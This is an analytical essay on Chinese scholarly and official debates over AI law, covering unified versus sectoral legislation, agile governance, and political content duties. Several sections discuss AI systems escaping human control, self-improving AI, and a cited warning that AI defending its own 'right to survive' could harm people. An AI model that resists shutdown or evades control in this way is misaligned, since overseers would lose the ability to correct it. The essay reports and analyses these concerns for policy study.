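Zhang Linghan had used the sentence to argue for lighter duties, and Shen used it to defend making rules at all. It can serve both purposes because it compares developing AI with not developing it, and nobody in this debate proposes the latter. Lawmakers and judges face much smaller decisions, such as whether a patient's family has to prove carelessness, or whether a publisher gets paid when a company trains a model on its books. Each answer shifts a burden from one group to another, and the sentence doesn't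 help anyone decide which group should bear it.

### One comprehensive law now, or later?

The scholars who want to help industry also disagree about timing. Several experts interviewed by the Procuratorate Daily referred to the Collingridge dilemma, from the philosophy of technology. When a technology is new, governments can still steer it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widely used that changing course is hard.

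Zhi Zhenfeng told the Legal Daily that China should continue with laws for particular fields and pass a unified AI law only when conditions are ripe. He said uses of AI differ so much between industries that a law covering all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. Before passing a comprehensive law, lawmakers must understand how AI itself develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules and supervision work. He didn't say how to measure any of these three conditions, and because the technology keeps changing, an opponent of the law could always say that the first hasn't been met.

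Ding Xiaodong takes a similar position. According to Xu and Zhang Limei, he would first meet practical needs with rules for particular sectors and uses, and consider a unified law later. Chen Jidong (2026) raises a related worry in the title of an article, *制定即消亡?*, by asking whether an AI law would be obsolete as soon as lawmakers enacted it.

Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University's law school, described to the Legal Daily a framework law with two parts. One would direct everyone in the industry toward certain social values and interests, and the other would set out who decides which questions and by what procedure. Because this law would contain few technical requirements, it would go out of date slowly. But companies would have to wait for the detailed rules, much as they would wait for the negative list under the Model Law.

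Xu and Zhang Limei cite with approval Shen's proposal that the national legislature pass the rules common to all AI and local legislatures write rules for particular uses. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told the Procuratorate Daily that he would rather amend existing laws in repeated cycles. Liu Yanhong of the China University of Political Science and Law rejected both a unified law and scattered legislation, and called for a "coordinated" model between them. Li Shiliang thinks a comprehensive law is necessary in the long run but wants lawmakers to proceed steadily.

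In 2024 Zhang Linghan supported a unified AI law and helped to write one. But in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), an article for China Daily's international edition, she praised China's "small, fast and targeted" rules instead. Regulators had first written rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, then on content labels and, in 2026, on AI companions that imitate people. She suggested that good governance may depend "less on a unified grand design" than on the ability to respond to new risks and refine the rules.

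She avoids an outright contradiction by calling this a transition toward a more comprehensive law, but her emphasis has changed. She now considers it a strength that China regulates observable problems rather than hypothetical ones, which makes a comprehensive law less urgent. She was also writing for foreign readers and presenting China's record as an alternative to other countries' models, which gave her less reason to dwell on what is missing.

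But targeted rules can't deliver everything the development side wants. Ministries can write these rules quickly because they rank below statutes, but for the same reason the rules can't create a copyright exception for training data or change who must prove fault. Zeng Lin, a lawyer, told the Procuratorate Daily that courts may use the 2023 generative AI measures to judge how careful a provider should have been, but not as the direct basis for deciding whether it infringed copyright. Zhi himself names data and intellectual property among the most important gaps. Closing them would require China's legislature to act, though not necessarily by passing a single AI law.

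## Which dangers do they think justify control?

Xue Lan argues for "agile governance" and wants light, quick rules for most AI. He also thinks humans might lose control of the most capable systems, and that this must be prevented in advance. He has not fully worked out how the two positions fit together.

### Agile governance

Xue explained agile governance to the podcaster Kaiser Kuo in *Agile Governance*, an episode recorded in Dalian in June 2026. Regulators normally gather all the evidence, look for gaps, consult experts and companies, and then put the text through a formal procedure. The leading AI models now change every few months or even weeks, so the technology has changed before the rule is finished. Xue concludes that regulators have to give up on being comprehensive and accurate, and act while their rules still have gaps.

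He described the other parts of the method on 30 April 2026, at an event on existential risks from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. He said that government and companies should stop playing cat and mouse and work on the risks together, and that officials should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, "except for clear danger to public interests". His answers appear in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

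The 2023 measures on generative AI are a good example of the speed he has in mind. Zou and Zhang (2025) recount in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the internet regulator published a draft on 11 April, took comments until 10 May, and issued the final text with six other departments on 13 July. A national statute can take several years. The regulators called the measures "interim", which leaves room to revise them.

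Xue told Sanders that China had built its system in stages, starting with principles, then passing basic laws on data and cybersecurity, and then adding regulations as new kinds of AI appeared. Leading companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments. He conceded that the system "still has weaknesses and problems" but didn't name any.

Light regulatory tools depend on officials' restraint, which companies can't enforce. In 2021, after years of leniency, Chinese regulators imposed heavy fines and sudden restrictions on the country's largest internet platforms. The campaign was quick, but it involved little of the partnership that Xue describes.

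### Can quick, partial rules prevent an irreversible loss?

In an interview with the People's Daily at the end of July 2026, translated in Pekingnology's *Let’s Talk It Through* (2026), Xue divided AI's dangers into three classes:

- malicious use or misuse
- loss of control, which he called "the most concerning one"
- systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society

He said misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge, while systemic effects were only starting because society had not yet adopted AI on a large scale.

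Xue's main worry is an AI system that keeps improving itself without human engineers. Nobody could then know how capable it might become, and he said this stage "must be avoided". He accepts that people may come to treat AI as a partner, but he thinks humans must keep ultimate control and never hand value judgements over to it. He noted that more people in the industry are asking whether it is time to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he didn't answer and described the danger again.

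Agile governance works by correcting mistakes. Regulators can amend a deepfake rule that misses a new kind of forgery, and the harm in the meantime is limited, but amending a rule doesn't bring back a system that has escaped human control. Xue recognizes part of this difficulty. He told the People's Daily that advance preparation is essential and that past experience is no guide to new problems. But in the same interview he praised China for introducing laws quickly "when a problem emerges", which would be too late for a system that has escaped control. His exception for "clear danger" doesn't solve this problem either, because the danger may not be clear until control is lost.

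*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in Science that Xue wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others, comes closest to a full answer. The English text and a Chinese translation appear in Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). The article proposes that governments write requirements in advance that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. It also calls for governments to be ready to license the development of systems that could evade human control, limit those systems' autonomy in important social roles, and halt their development and deployment. Developers of the most advanced AI would have to show that the risks are acceptable, as aircraft makers do.

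This could fit with agile governance if regulators started with rough thresholds and revised them often, as long as a threshold exists before any system reaches it. The difficulty is that current tests, as the article acknowledges, can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out. The article therefore calls for large safety margins. These would also hold back some harmless systems, and a regulator who prefers nudges would be reluctant to set them.

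Xue was one of many authors, and he may not want all these measures for China. When Sanders asked him two years later what China was doing about AI risks, he mentioned neither licences for advanced models nor a power to halt their development.

Xue was more specific about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Governance* (2026) reports a talk in March in which he cited an evaluation that found security problems in 36.8% of 3,984 add-on "skills" for OpenClaw, a popular agent tool. Xue argued that governance should move "from content security to behavioral security", that is, from what a system writes to what it does. He proposed restricting agents' permissions, monitoring the whole process and running agents in protected environments, so that people can check, interrupt and trace what they do. These measures suit his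 method because engineers can improve them after each failure, but they would do less against a system that could get round them.

### How widespread is the worry about loss of control?

Chinese authors don't all mean the same thing by loss of control (失控). CISS, a Tsinghua research centre on international security, found no definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing, according to its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The term can mean either that a system stops following its rules or its users' wishes, or that humans lose the ability to direct and manage it. A shopping chatbot that ignores its instructions is out of control in the first sense, but its owner can still switch it off.

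Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who spoke alongside Xue on Capitol Hill, means the second. In an interview with the People's Daily (2026), he argued that training a model on people's feedback, the usual way of teaching it human values, will probably fail with superintelligence. He would rather such a system develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. This is more an aspiration than a method, and regulators could hardly test for it. His policy advice is easier to apply. He says it is better "to slow down a bit", in China Daily's translation, and lay a solid foundation for safety than to risk a situation nobody can reverse. He directly disagrees here with the development-first scholars, who regard delay as the danger, although he also invokes the official formula of development and security.

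Other Chinese scientists have given similar warnings. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements, including one by Peking University computer scientists who thought an "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, wrote in 2020 that AI systems defending their own "right to survive" could harm people and bring disaster. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how many experts share the worry.

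Sun Xiaoxia, by contrast, counts the fear that AI will come to dominate humans as part of the "risk anxiety" he wants lawmakers to resist. But his own remedy, matching each system to its task, depends on assessing one version at a time, and an assessment of a system that rewrites itself would be out of date almost immediately.

Officials have also warned about loss of control. Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry and information technology, wants agile governance with fixed safety red lines. In China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026), he included loss of control in a short list of "red alert" issues for international rules. Xi Jinping called in 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American AI safety institute. According to the newsletter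 AI Safety in China, Zeng co-led a report on risks to "even human survival" for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organizes.

The scholars' draft laws only partly cover self-improving AI, the danger that worries Xue most. A system could improve itself in a laboratory long before anyone sells it. Version 1.0 of the Model Law, published by DigiChina, requires permits only for AI on the negative list. A regulator might list self-improving AI because it matters to the economy, but the draft's harm test doesn't obviously cover a system that nobody has attacked or misused.

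The Scholars' Draft, by Zhang and colleagues, has a separate article on general-purpose AI (Article 77), which requires developers to use "value alignment" and other technical means to make such AI safe, assess it regularly and report the results. But a laboratory that never released its system could claim the draft's exemption for scientific research, so the regulator might receive no report on the experiments Xue fears.

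### Ideological risk and the 2023 measures

Chinese rules are much more specific about political content than about loss of control. The security requirements for generative AI that a national standards committee issued in February 2024 cover both. In the passages that Wasil and Durgin translate, providers must "treat with caution" any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. But they must suspend service to any user who enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The same applies to inputs plainly designed to make the system produce such information.

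These requirements list violations of "core socialist values" among the main security risks, in both training data and model output. These are twelve official values, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and honesty, but the examples in the requirements are mostly political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the nation's image and damaging national unity. A later framework from the same committee, quoted by Zou and Zhang, lists "ideological security" alongside national security as something that false or biased AI output can threaten. On this reasoning, a model is dangerous because of what it may lead people to believe, even if it works as its developer intended.

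The duty itself comes from Article 4 of the 2023 generative AI measures. The April draft said that generated content should "embody" (体现) core socialist values. The July text requires those who provide or use the services to "adhere to" (坚持) them, and follows this with a list of banned content. Regulators did relax other parts of the draft:

- The July text covers only services offered to the public, which leaves out research and companies' internal tools.
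- Providers no longer have a three-month deadline to retrain a model that has produced unlawful content.
- The April draft required output to be true and accurate. The July text asks for effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable.
- The ban on content that "may disrupt economic and social order" disappeared.

The changes made compliance much more realistic, since no developer can guarantee that a language model's output will always be true, but they left the political core of the article in place.

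Scholars had been pressing for a lighter approach. Wang Liming, one of China's leading civil law scholars, argued in 2023 that falling behind technologically was the greatest danger the country faced. Zou and Zhang attribute the narrower scope and lighter duties to feedback from various participants in the consultation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, counts academics among those who shape China's AI rules, along with mid-level officials, technologists, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies. With so many people involved, it is hard to attribute any particular deletion to scholars.

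The Carnegie Endowment's later analysis (2025) suggests another reason for the softer text. In its account, the Party uses technology for economic growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong. In mid-2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Beijing was anxious to catch up. The July text fits this account, though it kept the values duty. If the pattern holds, the state's confidence has more effect on how much companies must do to meet their political duty, and how strictly officials enforce it, than on whether the duty exists.

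Writers in academic journals and Party outlets often approach the subject indirectly. In *生成式人工智能的智慧监管* (2025), Zhang Shuhua, who heads the political science institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Zhang Xiatian sort the risks of generative AI into five layers, one of which is content. They propose "smart regulation" that balances development with security, efficiency with fairness, and vitality with order. "Order" could justify a good deal of political control, though pairing it with vitality also implies that too much control would do damage.

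Zou Xuegeng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote about AI regulation in September 2026 for the Guangming Daily, which the Party publishes mainly for intellectuals. Although he was writing for a Party newspaper, he starts with fraud rather than ideology, describing criminals who use cloned faces and voices and the damage this does to trust (*Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translated by Cowhig, 2026). He praises the amended Cybersecurity Law for treating AI neither as a mere source of risk nor as exempt from regulation. "Let technology forever remain a tool of humans" (让技术永远成为人的工具), a July 2026 commentary in the Party's theoretical journal Qiushi under the pen name Wen Ping, is about human control.

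### What the drafts say about political content

Article 14 of the scholars' Model Law (version 1.0) requires AI activities to "adhere to socialist core values" and repeats the July measures' list of banned content almost word for word. It is broader than the measures in that it also covers research and development, which regulators had just excluded from them.

Enforcement of the values clause, Article 14, is weaker than the wording suggests. The draft's general penalties cover only breaches of Articles 34 to 51, and the draft sets no separate fine for breaching Article 14. A company that did so could still be punished under other laws, including criminal law.

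Article 47 of the Scholars' Draft requires AI service providers to prevent "false and harmful information" and any other content that laws and regulations prohibit, though the draft never mentions core socialist values. Providers that discover illegal content must stop it, remove it and report it to the regulator. Developers must also deal with prohibited information in their training data (Article 45). News organizations need a system for approving AI-assisted reports before release (Article 71), and providers of social media bots must control how much the bots publish and review the content (Article 73).

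Article 47 brings in most of the political prohibitions by referring to other laws and regulations, and the penalties in the Scholars' Draft apply to any breach of the law. A chatbot company could therefore face a larger fine over political content under the Scholars' Draft, which leaves out the official phrase, than under the draft that includes it. The Scholars' Draft does not cover free, open-source AI, but existing content rules would still apply to a public service built on it.

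### What silence can and can't show

Scholars in China can argue in print about copyright, liability and the cost of permits, but they can't openly argue that the Party should give up its control of information. So the omission of core socialist values from the Scholars' Draft shows neither agreement nor indifference. The drafters may have thought the phrase unnecessary because the 2023 measures already contain it, they may have disliked it and had no safe way to say so, or they may have preferred a cleaner legal text.

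The same caution applies to the Model Law. Its values clause may express conviction, or it may be there because any serious proposal to lawmakers has to contain one. Complaints are also hard to interpret. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei may have been thinking partly of content controls when they objected to "pan-securitization", but they kept "core social values" among the protections the law must preserve.

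Warnings about loss of control are easier to interpret, though not free of the problem. China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, an international statement that mentioned "issues of control", so Xue took little political risk when he signed the Science article in May 2024. Fang's warning came earlier and was not influenced by the declaration. Since Xi's remarks in 2026, scholars who repeat the concern may be sincere or may be following the leadership, and those who think it exaggerated have more reason to keep quiet. Wasil and Durgin used only public statements and say their work offers no insight into policymakers' private discussions.

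The Chinese version of Xue's Science article, on Tsinghua University's website, is weaker than the English in several places. It says governments must be prepared to "manage" (管理) the development of exceptionally capable systems, where the English says "license". It omits the English version's calls for mandatory whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It also says regulators "can" (可以) demand access for outside auditors, where the English says they "can and should". Political caution might explain these differences, but so might loose translation, because the Chinese keeps the article's most alarming passages, including the possible extinction of humanity and the call for governments to suspend dangerous development.
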